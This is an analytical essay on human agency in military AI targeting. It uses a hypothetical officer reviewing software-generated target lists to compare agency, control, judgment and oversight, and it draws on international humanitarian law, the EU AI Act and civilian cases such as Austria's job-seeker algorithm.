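# Human agency as the basis of responsible military use of artificial intelligence

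## Military AI and the people who use it

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to sort job applications, plan supplies, sift intelligence and help choose what to attack. Most of the debate is about the last use, because a mistake there can kill the wrong people. Much of that debate concerns human agency, which roughly means a person's ability to understand a system, decide in time and still change what happens. Many researchers and expert bodies treat this ability as a condition of responsible use and put it ahead of the machine's accuracy or speed.

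In a hypothetical case, an officer on the night shift in an air operations centre receives a list of forty recommended targets at two in the morning. Software has compiled it from drone video, satellite pictures and intercepted phone traffic. Each entry has a location, an image, a suggested weapon, an estimate of how many civilians are nearby and a confidence score. Entry 17 is a warehouse on the edge of a town, which the software has identified as a rocket store with a confidence score of 0.91. The aircraft need their orders within the hour, so the officer has ninety seconds to approve or reject each entry.

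### Software that advises and weapons that attack

An officer may use a decision-support system to help make a decision. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes these systems as computer tools that supply information for a decision, while a person interprets the output and acts on it. Some only organise and flag sensor data. Others make predictions, such as where enemy troops will move, or recommend a course of action or a target. One product may do all of this.

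The United States uses the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir built. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) describes it as a digital map display already in use in every American regional command. Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026) quotes a Pentagon official who said at a conference that the number of users had grown from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said at the same conference that Maven had helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of war against Iran, an average of about one every four minutes. The pace was faster during one 96-hour stretch, when American forces used over 2,000 munitions against 2,000 separate targets, according to a sworn statement by Stanley that Task & Purpose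 confirmed as authentic in *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it*.

*Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, finds no earlier American campaign in modern history with precision strikes at this rate, and says AI seemingly made it possible. But many teams work at once, so four minutes per target doesn't mean that each decision took four minutes. The number of strikes also doesn't show how long anyone looked at a target, or how many targets the software identified correctly.

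Once a person activates an autonomous weapon system, it selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. It does this by matching what its sensors detect against a profile that people programmed beforehand. Such a system does not have to contain AI. Some experts, for example, class landmines as autonomous weapons.

A more modern example is the Ukrainian army's use of loitering munitions, which are drones that carry a warhead, circle over an area and then dive onto a target. A person normally approves the attack, but Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, cites reports from 2023 and 2024 that some Ukrainian munitions, once launched by a person, strike without human approval in the last stage of flight. Sari (2026), in a University of Exeter working paper, notes that militaries have so far used autonomous weapons mainly against targets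 such as enemy missiles and military aircraft, in places with few civilians. Sari expects machine learning to widen the range of targets and places.

If an autonomous weapon mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, it attacks the bus unless something stops it. Decision-support software that makes the same mistake harms the passengers only if a person believes its output and acts on it. Blanchard and Bruun therefore hold that safety with decision support depends on whether users can challenge, correct or ignore that output.

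Blanchard and Bruun conclude that how a system is classified can depend more on how a unit sets it up and what orders the unit is under than on its hardware. The same machine can therefore be classified in different ways. The American Patriot air-defence system, for example, has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to fire at a target the system has detected, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires on its own.

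### From finding a target to reviewing the strike

Soldiers call the process of identifying and striking a target the kill chain. Military doctrines divide it into steps differently, and in practice the steps overlap and sometimes happen in reverse order. Before any of them begins, political leaders and senior commanders decide what the campaign is meant to achieve. AI plays little direct part in that decision so far, although wargaming software may influence it. The warehouse at entry 17 then goes through six steps.

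Drones, satellites and intercepts produce far more material than people can review. Joseph Votel, a retired general who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his staff often left a lot of information "on the floor" because there were too few analysts. Software can now search the video and flag vehicles or buildings, and Maven can combine separate data streams for commanders. Intelligence analysts decide what to examine more closely, but largely from what the software shows them.

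Next, somebody has to identify the target. In the invented case, trucks have been visiting the warehouse at night, in a pattern that resembles the traffic at known rocket stores. Software can similarly nominate people as targets by comparing their daily habits with those of people already under suspicion. Israel's Gospel system, reportedly used in Gaza, pools intelligence from many sources to recommend targets. *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*, from the European policy institute cep, lists Gospel and Lavender among several Israeli systems used across the kill chain. Formally, planners and intelligence analysts still choose and validate the targets. *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) describes the 230-page American manual for that work, which warns that carelessness can do strategic damage.

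Assessing the target means working out what an attack would do. Planners estimate the harm to civilians, choose a weapon and a time, and take legal advice. AI can help them map power and water lines or refine the damage estimate, and one American start-up has advertised a chatbot for choosing munitions. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a Palantir tool that searches news reports, aid workers' documents, videos and social media posts for signs of civilians near a target. Staff rarely have time to search this material by hand. The tool was shown in a demonstration, which is evidence of what it can do but not of how units use it under pressure. Still, if a family has posted that they are sheltering in a targeted warehouse, staff may not find the post in time without such software.

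A commander, or someone to whom the commander has delegated the authority, approves or rejects a target. *Responsible by Design* (2025), the report of GC REAIM, a global commission on military AI that the Dutch government launched, describes how commanders and operators making such decisions follow rules of engagement, the orders on when they may use force, and consult legal and other advisers. Software has no formal role in this decision, but by the time entry 17 reaches the officer, software has picked the warehouse out of the video, labelled it, estimated the civilians nearby and given it a place in the list. In April 2026, the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine that allows AI a larger role in designating targets, according to *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), which relies on internal documents that Bloomberg saw.

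A pilot, a missile crew or a drone operator then carries out the strike, and AI may help by tracking a moving target or suggesting which aircraft is free. Israel's "Where's Daddy?" system reportedly uses phone locations to alert operators when a person they have already selected arrives at a given place. Autonomous weapons operate only at this step. A unit that sends one decides earlier, and more generally, to attack a type of target in a certain area, and the weapon selects the particular object to hit.

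Finally, analysts use new images to judge whether the attack destroyed the target and whom it hurt. Software can do an initial damage assessment. Commanders decide whether to strike again and whether anything went wrong that needs investigation.

### In, on and off the loop

Specialists often describe a person's role in an attack in terms of a decision-making loop. A person in the loop must authorise the attack before it happens, as when a Patriot crew fires in manual mode. A person on the loop supervises a system that can find targets and fire at them by itself, and may have only a short time to veto an attack. When people are off the loop, no one takes part after launch. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites definitions that call this "out of the loop".

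These terms don't exactly match the legal and policy ones. Bode connects autonomous weapons with the off-the-loop arrangement. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), also counts a weapon as autonomous when an operator is watching and can override it. It classes weapons that attack only what an operator has selected as "semi-autonomous". Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, says that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

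The American policy directive requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it leaves open what is appropriate and when. Contrary to common belief, it does not require a human in the loop, as Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

A bigger problem is that the vocabulary describes only a person's position in the process. The officer with ninety seconds for each target is in the loop, but she would be equally in the loop if she had a whole day for each, a colleague to argue with and the raw video to hand. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a congressional hearing in September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports her argument that the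 person making the final decision often lacks the time, the information or the ability to challenge a recommendation.

### What the officer has to judge

International humanitarian law, which limits how wars may be fought, applies to an attack whatever kind of system is used. Three of its rules matter most for targeting. Distinction allows attackers to aim only at military objectives and people who are fighting, never at civilians or civilian property. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Precaution requires attackers to take constant care to spare civilians, including by doing everything feasible to check the target and by choosing means and timing that keep civilian harm low.

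So the officer has to decide whether the warehouse stores rockets, whether destroying it is worth the danger to the houses next door, and whether she could gather more information or wait for a better time. A score of 0.91 is relevant to the first question but doesn't help her weigh the danger to the houses. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) warns that protection for civilians may gradually weaken as militaries accept limited human judgment and "substitute probabilistic outputs for qualitative judgments" that the law requires.

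One natural way to judge the officer's software is to count its mistakes. If tests showed that it mistook civilian buildings for military ones less often than experienced officers do, worrying about her ninety seconds might seem misguided, since a slower and more thoughtful officer could kill more civilians. Stanley recommends AI on similar grounds, as a way for military leaders to make better decisions faster. Joseph Chapa, a former officer and scholar of military ethics who spoke at the same hearing as Mysyshyn, also wanted more attention paid to whether the machine relies on statistical inference, how it fails in a particular environment, and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterwards.

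Yet many people in the debate ask first what the officer can still do, and only then how well the machine works. GC REAIM begins with "fundamental questions about human agency, responsibility, and accountability" and discusses the reliability of AI outputs under that heading. Blanchard and Bruun report wide acceptance that people must retain agency in targeting decisions, though the exact terms are disputed. Legal experts who spoke to CNN about the speed of AI-assisted strikes asked when and how often a human needs to be involved.

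## What human agency means, and how it differs from control and judgment

Assessing how much agency the officer has requires a definition of agency. The most detailed one for military purposes comes from AutoPractices, a research project that Bode led at the University of Southern Denmark. It appears in the Center for War Studies' *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), a toolkit of good practice to which 49 military, legal, technical and other experts contributed.

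On this definition, a person with agency understands a system and can "reasonably foresee" its behavior and effects "in a relevant context". She can also think the matter over and choose a suitable response "in a timely manner", and her actions can change how the system is used. She needs all of these abilities at once, so someone who understands a system perfectly but can't affect its use lacks agency.

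### Losing one part at a time

Suppose the warehouse at entry 17 really belongs to a bakery, which takes in flour at night. The officer could fail to save it for different reasons.

She might not understand the software. Suppose she has a whole day for each target, and no aircraft will leave without her approval, but nobody has told her that the software learned to recognise rocket stores mainly from trucks arriving after dark. She reads the file twice, finds the trucks and the score of 0.91, and approves the strike. She thought about it and her decision counted, but she had no means of foreseeing that the software would mistake a bakery for a rocket store. The words "in a relevant context" matter here because she may know from her training that the software does well with desert depots, but that won't help her much on the edge of a town.

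She might instead lack time. In this version, she knows about the trucks, and any entry she rejects comes off the list. Twenty minutes of video would show her people loading bread into vans, but she has only ninety seconds.

Or she might have both the knowledge and the day, and work out that the building is a bakery and reject it. That would still change nothing, because her headquarters sent the list to the aircrews an hour ago and she has no way to recall it.

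Agency in this sense is a capacity, which people can have without using. An officer with a free day, a good grasp of the software and a working veto still has agency if she spends the day playing cards, which is why her superiors would blame her. The Center for War Studies blurs this point slightly by presenting its formula as a definition of the "exercise" of agency.

The project also applies the definition to the engineers, buyers, testers and commanders who deal with a system before the officer sees it. Some of the experts thought the wording was mainly about the moment of use, although most of their own answers were about much earlier stages.

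### Shorter definitions, and acting for a reason

In the 2025 policy brief, Bode describes agency as the capacity to decide and act, and ties it to making choices by reasoning. At a United Nations meeting in Geneva in June 2026, Bode (2026) called it "the intentional capacity to take actions and affect outcomes". Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher interviewed in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), uses the term more broadly, not just for armed forces. For Boudreaux, agency is what lets people "set and pursue every other value that we care about".

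Bode's short definitions, read literally, cover too much. The officer who approves the strike on the bakery without understanding the software has made a choice, acted intentionally and affected an outcome. Bode clearly doesn't think that is enough, because the Geneva talk also includes a warning about nominal human control, in which people formally decide but lack the time, information or mental capacity to do it properly. The longer definition states conditions that Bode assumes in the short ones.

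Philosophers have mostly used "agency" for something easier to achieve. Elizabeth Anscombe argued in *Intention* (1957) that an action is intentional if it makes sense to ask the person "Why are you doing that?" and expect a reason. Donald Davidson, in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), added that the reason, a desire combined with a belief, also causes the action. In one of his examples, a person flips a switch to light a room and unknowingly alerts a prowler outside. This single action is intentional as lighting the room but not as alerting the prowler.

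The officer is in the same position. If asked why she pressed the key, she would say that she wanted to destroy some rockets and believed they were in the warehouse. She intentionally approved a strike on a rocket store and unintentionally destroyed a bakery, and for Davidson she is the agent of both. She can therefore be an agent in his sense while lacking agency in the AutoPractices team's sense, which concerns whether she was in a position to decide well.

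### Control, judgment, oversight and moral agency

Control is a person's power to direct, limit or stop a system. An air-defence operator might have an off switch that works perfectly but a screen that shows airliners and enemy missiles as identical dots. The operator has control but lacks agency, because they can stop the next launch but can't tell whether they should.

Judgment is the weighing of facts, law and values before a decision. An officer who works out that a building is a bakery after the target list has been sent has judged the case well, but she has no agency because her judgment can't affect the strike.

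Control also differs from judgment. *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a United States working paper for UN talks on autonomous weapons, points out that an operator may have meaningful control over every aspect of a weapon and still use hardly any judgment, if she only presses a button by reflex whenever the weapon recommends a strike. Taking control away from people can also serve their intentions. A US Air Force system does what any pilot would want by taking over an aircraft when it is about to hit the ground and handing it back once the danger has passed.

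This distinction matters to governments. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) reports that the American delegation at the UN talks in March 2026 refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Over 70 states wanted a binding standard of "meaningful human control" or "context-appropriate human judgment and control". The Americans worry that a fixed standard of control would rule out useful weapons, because the right amount of human involvement varies by weapon and mission.

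Oversight means watching a system and checking what it does. People can have agency without oversight. In *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, a paper from the British defence ministry's research laboratory, Boardman and McNeish note that live supervision may be impossible when an enemy blocks communications or when a defensive weapon has to react too fast. In such cases, commanders can set limits beforehand on where, when and how a system may act. A commander who understands a loitering munition, confines it to an empty stretch of sea for one hour and then launches it has agency over its use, even if nobody can watch it afterwards.

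Moral agency is the capacity to grasp moral reasons and act on them, which makes someone a fit object of praise and blame. The officer has it at two in the morning with ninety seconds per target, just as she has it at lunch. She knows that bombing a bakery is wrong and would refuse to do it if she knew. What she lacks is agency over entry 17. (Whether a machine could ever be a moral agent is a separate dispute.)

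### Control as tracking and tracing

Some writers use "control" to mean much more than the ability to switch a system on or off. The usual phrase in the debate on autonomous weapons is "meaningful human control", which the campaign group Article 36 popularised, but for years policymakers had no detailed theory of what made control meaningful. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) developed one from the philosophy of free will.

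Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of when people are morally responsible for ordinary actions. The theory requires that the mental process behind an action be able to respond to reasons and be the person's own. Someone with agoraphobia may know they should go outside to help a stranger in the street but be unable to do it, so the process doesn't respond to a reason they fully accept. Someone acting after brainwashing fails the second condition, because the reasons behind the action are somebody else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply similar conditions to a weapon, its software and the people around it, which they treat as one large decision process.

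They call their version of responding to reasons "tracking". A system tracks human reasons if its behaviour would change whenever the morally relevant reasons or facts changed. If there were children in the warehouse, the system would detect them, and if there were none, it wouldn't report any. If the children gave the commander a reason to call off the attack, the system would hold its fire.

The condition covers what would happen in other circumstances because a system can be right for the wrong reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies without a mistake by using the snow in the background of most wolf photographs. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. The officer's software has the same flaw if it responds to trucks at night, even if every rocket store it has found so far was real. A good record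 therefore doesn't prove that a system tracks what matters. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that someone has to set a reasonable threshold, short of perfection, for how reliably a system must respond.

"Tracing" is their version of the demand that the process be a person's own. They explain it with a drunk driver who can't drive safely at the moment of the crash but is still responsible, because responsibility traces back to the decision to drink before driving. Similarly, it must be possible to trace what a weapon does to at least one person who helped design or use it. That person must be able to understand what the system can do and that others may rightly blame her for its effects.

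The same person has to meet both requirements. Suppose the programmers know the system's limits well but think its use is the commanders' business. The commanders accept that they are responsible, but they have had little training and overestimate the system. Nobody intends harm, yet there is a responsibility gap, meaning a harm for which someone should be responsible but no one can fairly be held responsible.

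This account doesn't require a person to approve each attack. A commander can control a weapon from far away and well in advance, though Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders currently understand such weapons well enough. A system can also be under human control, in their view, if it tracks the reasons of its designers or of lawmakers but not those of its operator. Control in their sense therefore differs from agency, because a weapon could be under meaningful human control while the officer operating it had almost no agency. Whether that would be acceptable depends on whose reasons ought to count, and their account leaves that open to disagreement.

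### Why some researchers moved from "control" to "agency"

Bode argues that "agency" covers more of what matters than "control" does. At first, people used "control" to refer to the last step of an attack, which drew attention away from earlier work such as preparing the data. "Control" also suggests that influence runs only from a person to a tool, but the software also affects what the officer looks at, in what order, and with what number next to it.

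Stanford FSI's *Who Holds the Reins?*, an essay on AI in warfare, makes a similar point about choice architecture, or how someone's options are arranged. If a system determines which options a person sees and how many, she may keep control over her actions while the reasoning behind them is no longer her own. *Map of Practices* (Nadibaidze, 2025), an earlier AutoPractices document, warns against using AI in ways that narrow people's options, for example by leaving them only a veto or a nominal approval.

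These reasons aren't equally strong. As Bode acknowledges, other researchers had already extended "control" to the whole life of a system, from research to retirement. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's version of control also covers what a person understands. The two-way influence is a better reason, because an inspector could examine every switch on a machine without learning how the machine affects its user. The Center for War Studies still writes "human control/agency" in several places.

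"Agency" is a vaguer term than "control", and it is harder to test for. An engineer can test whether a stop button works and how many seconds it takes, but there is no obvious way to test for agency. Bode concedes that the concept is open to "many, diverging" interpretations. Stanford FSI uses "agency" only for control over actions and calls control over one's reasoning "cognitive autonomy". A government that wanted to avoid a strict rule might well prefer the term "agency" for this reason.

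One reply is that "control" becomes just as vague once "meaningful" is added to it. Boardman and McNeish report that several states and the legal scholar Jonathan Kwik find "meaningful human control" too ambiguous for law or policy. They list rival terms, including "participation", "supervision", "judgment" and "agency".

A better reply is that people can test agency one part at a time. Boardman and McNeish describe six dimensions that a NATO team developed, all of them matters of degree:

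- how well the person understands the situation
- how well she understands the system
- how well she can predict what it will do
- how much time she has
- how freely she can choose among the possible courses of action
- how far she can change the system's behaviour, either live or by setting limits in advance

The team called these dimensions of human *control*, but they closely match the AutoPractices definition of *agency*, which suggests that part of the dispute is only about words. An air force could also check these dimensions in an exercise. It could add a few bakeries to the officer's list, ask her to predict which entries the software has wrong, time her, and see whether the entries she rejects disappear from the aircrews' orders.

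RAND's *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* takes a more mathematical approach, measuring, among other things, the size and membership of the smallest group that can settle a decision. If two officers once had to agree on a strike, and one officer and a piece of software can now settle it, people have lost some agency. This measure shows who has the power to decide but not whether the remaining officer understands what she is deciding, so it could at best supplement an exercise like the one with the bakeries.

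So agency is testable, at least in parts, but someone still has to decide how much is enough. Testing whether a person can "reasonably" foresee effects or decide in a "timely" manner requires a threshold for each. "Meaningful" control and the American "appropriate levels" of judgment have the same problem.

### What "precondition" means

People who call human agency a precondition of responsible use may be making any of three claims. These are worth distinguishing because different evidence bears on each.

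The conceptual claim is that responsibility requires agency. If the officer couldn't have known about the bakery, or couldn't have changed anything, it is a mistake to call her responsible for destroying it. Boardman and McNeish similarly reason that people whom an organisation includes mainly to satisfy policy have little or no agency, and so couldn't be responsible for what the system does. The claim needs careful wording because a person may have had agency earlier and given it up, as the drunk driver did. Somebody else may also have had agency, such as the commander who gave the officer ninety seconds per target.

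The legal claim is that armed forces can't comply with international humanitarian law unless people have agency. The Center for War Studies calls agency "the basis for legal compliance". In Geneva, Bode more cautiously called it an emerging requirement and a "possible condition" for compliance. According to the Lieber Institute, the United States agrees that existing law requires human judgment on distinction, proportionality and precaution, but denies that it requires a fixed standard of control. States could strengthen or weaken the legal claim by changing the law.

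The practical argument for human agency is that outcomes are worse without it. The Center for War Studies argues that AI systems can behave unpredictably, that people with real agency are a safeguard against this, and that people who merely approve outputs may gradually lose the skill to decide for themselves. This is an empirical claim that may be true of only some tasks. The United States points to defensive systems such as the Phalanx, which can hit incoming missiles much faster and more accurately than a human gunner could.

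CNA (2018), an American research organisation that analyses military operations, found that about half of the civilian harm caused by American forces resulted from misidentification, which human judgment at the moment of firing had not prevented. CNA concluded that policy should focus on reducing mistaken attacks rather than on procedures such as human control. The finding is good evidence against relying on human judgment at the moment of firing, but weaker evidence against relying on human agency, because the people who fired may have lacked the time or information that agency requires.

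A more accurate machine would weaken the practical claim, and perhaps defeat it for some tasks, but it wouldn't affect the conceptual one. Even if the software never made a mistake, the officer would be no more responsible for strikes she could neither understand nor stop. This is a large part of why someone can admire a system's accuracy and still put human agency first.

Whichever claim people have in mind, a precondition is necessary but not sufficient. A driver needs a licence to drive legally, but a licensed driver can still speed. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who knows that an autonomous weapon can't comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. The commander understands the weapon, decides freely and gets the intended result. The attack is unlawful even though the weapon is under meaningful human control. The Center for War Studies excludes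 such people from its toolkit by assuming that those who exercise agency act in good faith and don't intend to break the law.

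## Human agency in civilian AI, and what war changes

The computer scientist Batya Friedman and the psychologist Peter Kahn published "Human Agency and Responsible Computing" in 1992, long before armed forces had AI that could recommend targets. Boutin, in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, lists it among the early works on responsibility for AI.

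Friedman and Kahn argued that people, and never the computer, are responsible for harm that a computer contributes to. They thought that only something with intentions can be responsible, and that computers, at least of any kind then conceivable, have none. For the second claim they drew on the philosopher John Searle, who held that a computer manipulates symbols by rules without understanding what the symbols mean.

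Many philosophers reject Searle's premise, but even someone who thinks machines can act needn't hold them responsible. Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, credit AI systems with some degree of agency, which they define as a capacity to act on the world and on or with other agents. A loitering munition could have that capacity and still not be an appropriate target of blame.

Friedman and Kahn also argued, more practically, that bad design can distort people's sense of their own agency. If a system gives its users mechanical work and little idea of what the work is for, they may stop feeling accountable for the result. If it imitates a person, with apparent wishes and intentions, they may blame the system instead of themselves. One of their examples was APACHE, a program that predicted whether intensive-care patients would survive. It only gave advice, and doctors decided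 when to withdraw life support. Friedman and Kahn feared that staff would come to follow the advice out of habit, until even an experienced doctor found it hard to challenge.

### From a principle to a legal rule

A group of experts appointed by the European Commission in 2018 brought the idea into European policy by writing the Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The group revised its draft after receiving more than 500 public comments. The guidelines list seven requirements, with "human agency and oversight" first, technical robustness and safety second, and accountability last, though the group stated that all seven were equally important.

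The group's first requirement was that systems support their users' agency and that people can oversee them. It didn't ask for a person to approve every decision, which it considered often impossible or undesirable. It also held that the less people can oversee a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs. On this view, good testing can partly make up for weak oversight, so oversight is more of a trade-off than a precondition.

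The group's "agency" is largely the user's freedom to make her own choices. *User Autonomy* (Friedman and Nissenbaum, 1996) had similarly defined autonomy as the capability to act on one's own decisions, reasons and goals. A patient considering an operation needs this kind of agency for her own sake, while the officer with the forty targets needs agency for the sake of the people the bombs could hit.

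The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, turned part of the principle into law. Its Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, including many that employers, schools, lenders and police forces use. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

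- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output too much
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

When an AI system identifies someone from a distance, such as by their face, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can waive this requirement for police and border forces.

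The list is close to the AutoPractices definition of agency, since it covers understanding, deciding and acting, but it doesn't mention time. It doesn't entitle an overseer to more than ninety seconds for each decision, although a court might rule that nobody can "effectively" oversee a system at that speed. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) points out that the Act also divides the duty to reduce automation bias unevenly between the companies that provide a system and the organisations that use it. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but the employer decides how quickly each person must get through cases.

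Article 14 doesn't bind anyone yet. Its main provisions were due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law that amended the Act in July, postponed them because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. The rule will apply from 2 December 2027 to sensitive uses such as hiring and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

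Armed forces won't have to comply even then, because the EU AI Act excludes systems for exclusively military, defence or national security purposes. *Recital 24* explains that national security is the sole responsibility of the member states under the EU treaties, and that public international law is the "more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force. Both reasons concern who should make the rules, and neither implies that human agency matters less in war.

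The exclusion depends on what a system is for, so the Act can cover one use of a product and not another. If a company sells image-recognition software to both a police force and an air force, the company must meet the Act's requirements, but the air force may use the software without following them. If the air force later lends its own targeting software to the police, the police must comply with the Act when they use it. Verfassungsblog, a forum on constitutional law, reports that negotiators added the exclusion in the final stages of the talks. It also notes that national security, which the Act excludes, is hard to separate from public security, which the Act covers.

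### A job centre in Austria

Austria's public employment service developed an algorithm in the late 2010s to estimate each job seeker's chance of finding work. The algorithm sorted people into groups with good, middling and poor chances, and the service planned to concentrate expensive help, such as training courses, on the middle group. Counsellors kept the final decision, and the algorithm was only a "second opinion", a phrase discussed by Green (2021), who criticises such arrangements.

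In 2018 the designers published one version of the formula. It adds up points for a person's characteristics and converts the total into a probability of finding work. Being a woman subtracts 0.14 points and being 50 or older subtracts 0.70. Caring for someone subtracts 0.15, but only for women. A young man with no other recorded advantages or disadvantages has a total of 0.10, which gives him a 52% chance. A woman of 55 who looks after a relative, and is otherwise like him, has a total of −0.89 and a 29% chance.

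Johannes Kopf, who led the service, defended the formula as a description of the labour market, where employers do hire such women less often. That may be accurate, but if the service gives a woman less training because of it, past prejudice harms her in training as well as in hiring. A counsellor who sees only the woman's group can't tell whether her low score reflects her skills or other people's prejudice. The officer has the same difficulty with a score of 0.91 that actually reflects trucks arriving after dark.

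The counsellor may also be reluctant to disagree with the score. Agreeing takes no effort, but moving someone into another group requires a reason, which the counsellor may have to defend to a manager. If the woman then misses a course that would have got her a job, it isn't clear whom she should blame. The designers can say that the counsellor decided, the counsellor can point to the score, and the managers can reply that the score was only a second opinion.

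She did at least have institutions on her side. Austria's data protection authority halted the planned rollout in 2020, and years of litigation followed.

### Green's objection to human oversight

Green, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and found two flaws. First, people mostly can't do what the policies expect. They are bad at recognising when an algorithm is wrong, so they accept some of its mistakes and override some of its good advice. Second, the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable. An agency whose system is inaccurate or unfair can answer its critics by saying that a person always makes the final decision. That person takes the blame when something goes wrong.

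One of Green's cases comes from Detroit, where police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 for a theft he hadn't committed. Face-recognition software had matched his driving licence photo to a blurred security image. The document reporting the match warned that it was only a lead, not grounds for arrest, so in theory a detective had to investigate further. This requirement for human checking didn't protect Williams, but it let the police chief later blame the arrest on sloppy detective work.

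More diligence wouldn't necessarily help. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* describes a hypothetical program, DocBot, that diagnoses 90% of cases correctly, while human doctors manage 80%. If each diagnosis is a yes or no, and the program and the doctor make their mistakes independently, they will disagree in 26 cases out of 100, and DocBot will be right in 18 of those. A conscientious doctor who overrides the program whenever she disagrees will be wrong in more than two-thirds of those cases. To improve on DocBot, she has to pick out the other eight, and for that she probably needs information the program lacks, such as a symptom that nobody typed in.

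People can sometimes tell when an algorithm is wrong. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer calls about possible child abuse or neglect see a risk score for each family. When a technical fault produced wrong scores, the staff overrode many of them. Green accepts this case as a partial exception. The staff had the caller's account as well as the score, so they had some independent way to notice when a score made no sense.

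*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) sets four conditions for effective oversight: the overseer needs enough power over the system and its effects, access to the relevant facts, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Power and access are also parts of agency, but good intentions are not. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) examines how to check whether a real arrangement meets Article 14, which traditional compliance tests can't easily do. The European Data Protection Supervisor warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that adding a person doesn't in itself ensure better outcomes and shouldn't be used to deflect accountability.

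Anyone who makes these replies concedes much of Green's case. Green mostly describes nominal human control, which those who put agency first also reject. But the argument is also a problem for their position. If people can't evaluate a system's outputs even with plenty of time and training, its operators will never have agency over individual decisions, and requiring agency means either banning the system or looking for agency elsewhere.

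Green looks to institutions. A government agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review the justification democratically, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with approval. This still depends on people who understand a system and can refuse it, but they make that decision before anyone uses it. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), a study of AI agents in a biology laboratory, likewise includes "steering", in which users set an agent's task, permissions and limits before it starts. The researchers found that steering, live monitoring and later auditing were all necessary, and that each had limits.

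### What is different in war

Armed forces have the same trouble with oversight. Boutin doubts that a person who formally approves AI recommendations can really evaluate them, since AI works at a speed and scale beyond human understanding. But war differs from a job centre or a hospital in ways that affect how much human agency matters.

Killing can be lawful in war. A hospital can count every death from a wrong diagnosis as an error, but the number of people killed in an attack doesn't determine whether it was lawful, because proportionality depends on what the attacker expected beforehand. If two strikes kill the same number of civilians, one may be a crime and the other lawful. Engineers therefore have no simple list of right answers to score the software against. This strengthens the case for human agency, since somebody has to weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage,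 but it doesn't show that they have to do so separately for each target. Gunners can lawfully shell an enemy trench without considering each soldier in it.

People affected by an attack haven't consented to it and can seldom appeal. People in civilian life don't always consent to algorithms either. Robert Williams didn't, but he was alive to contest the match, and prosecutors dropped the case. The bakers at entry 17 don't know that there is a list, and if the officer doesn't notice the mistake, there may be no later chance for anyone to correct it. This is a strong reason to want her to have agency, but an equally strong reason to want accurate software, since the bakers would presumably prefer whichever arrangement was less likely to kill them.

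An enemy tries to fool targeting software, unlike a disease, which doesn't try to fool a doctor. Boutin notes that slight changes to an image can make a recognition algorithm misidentify its contents. In a foreword to the GC REAIM report, two Dutch ministers warn that AI's skill with patterns can become a weakness if the training data don't match the situation on the ground or if someone manipulates the algorithm. An enemy who learned that the software looks for trucks at night could move its rockets by day and send empty trucks to the bakery. A test score from before the war would then be a poor guide to the software's current accuracy.

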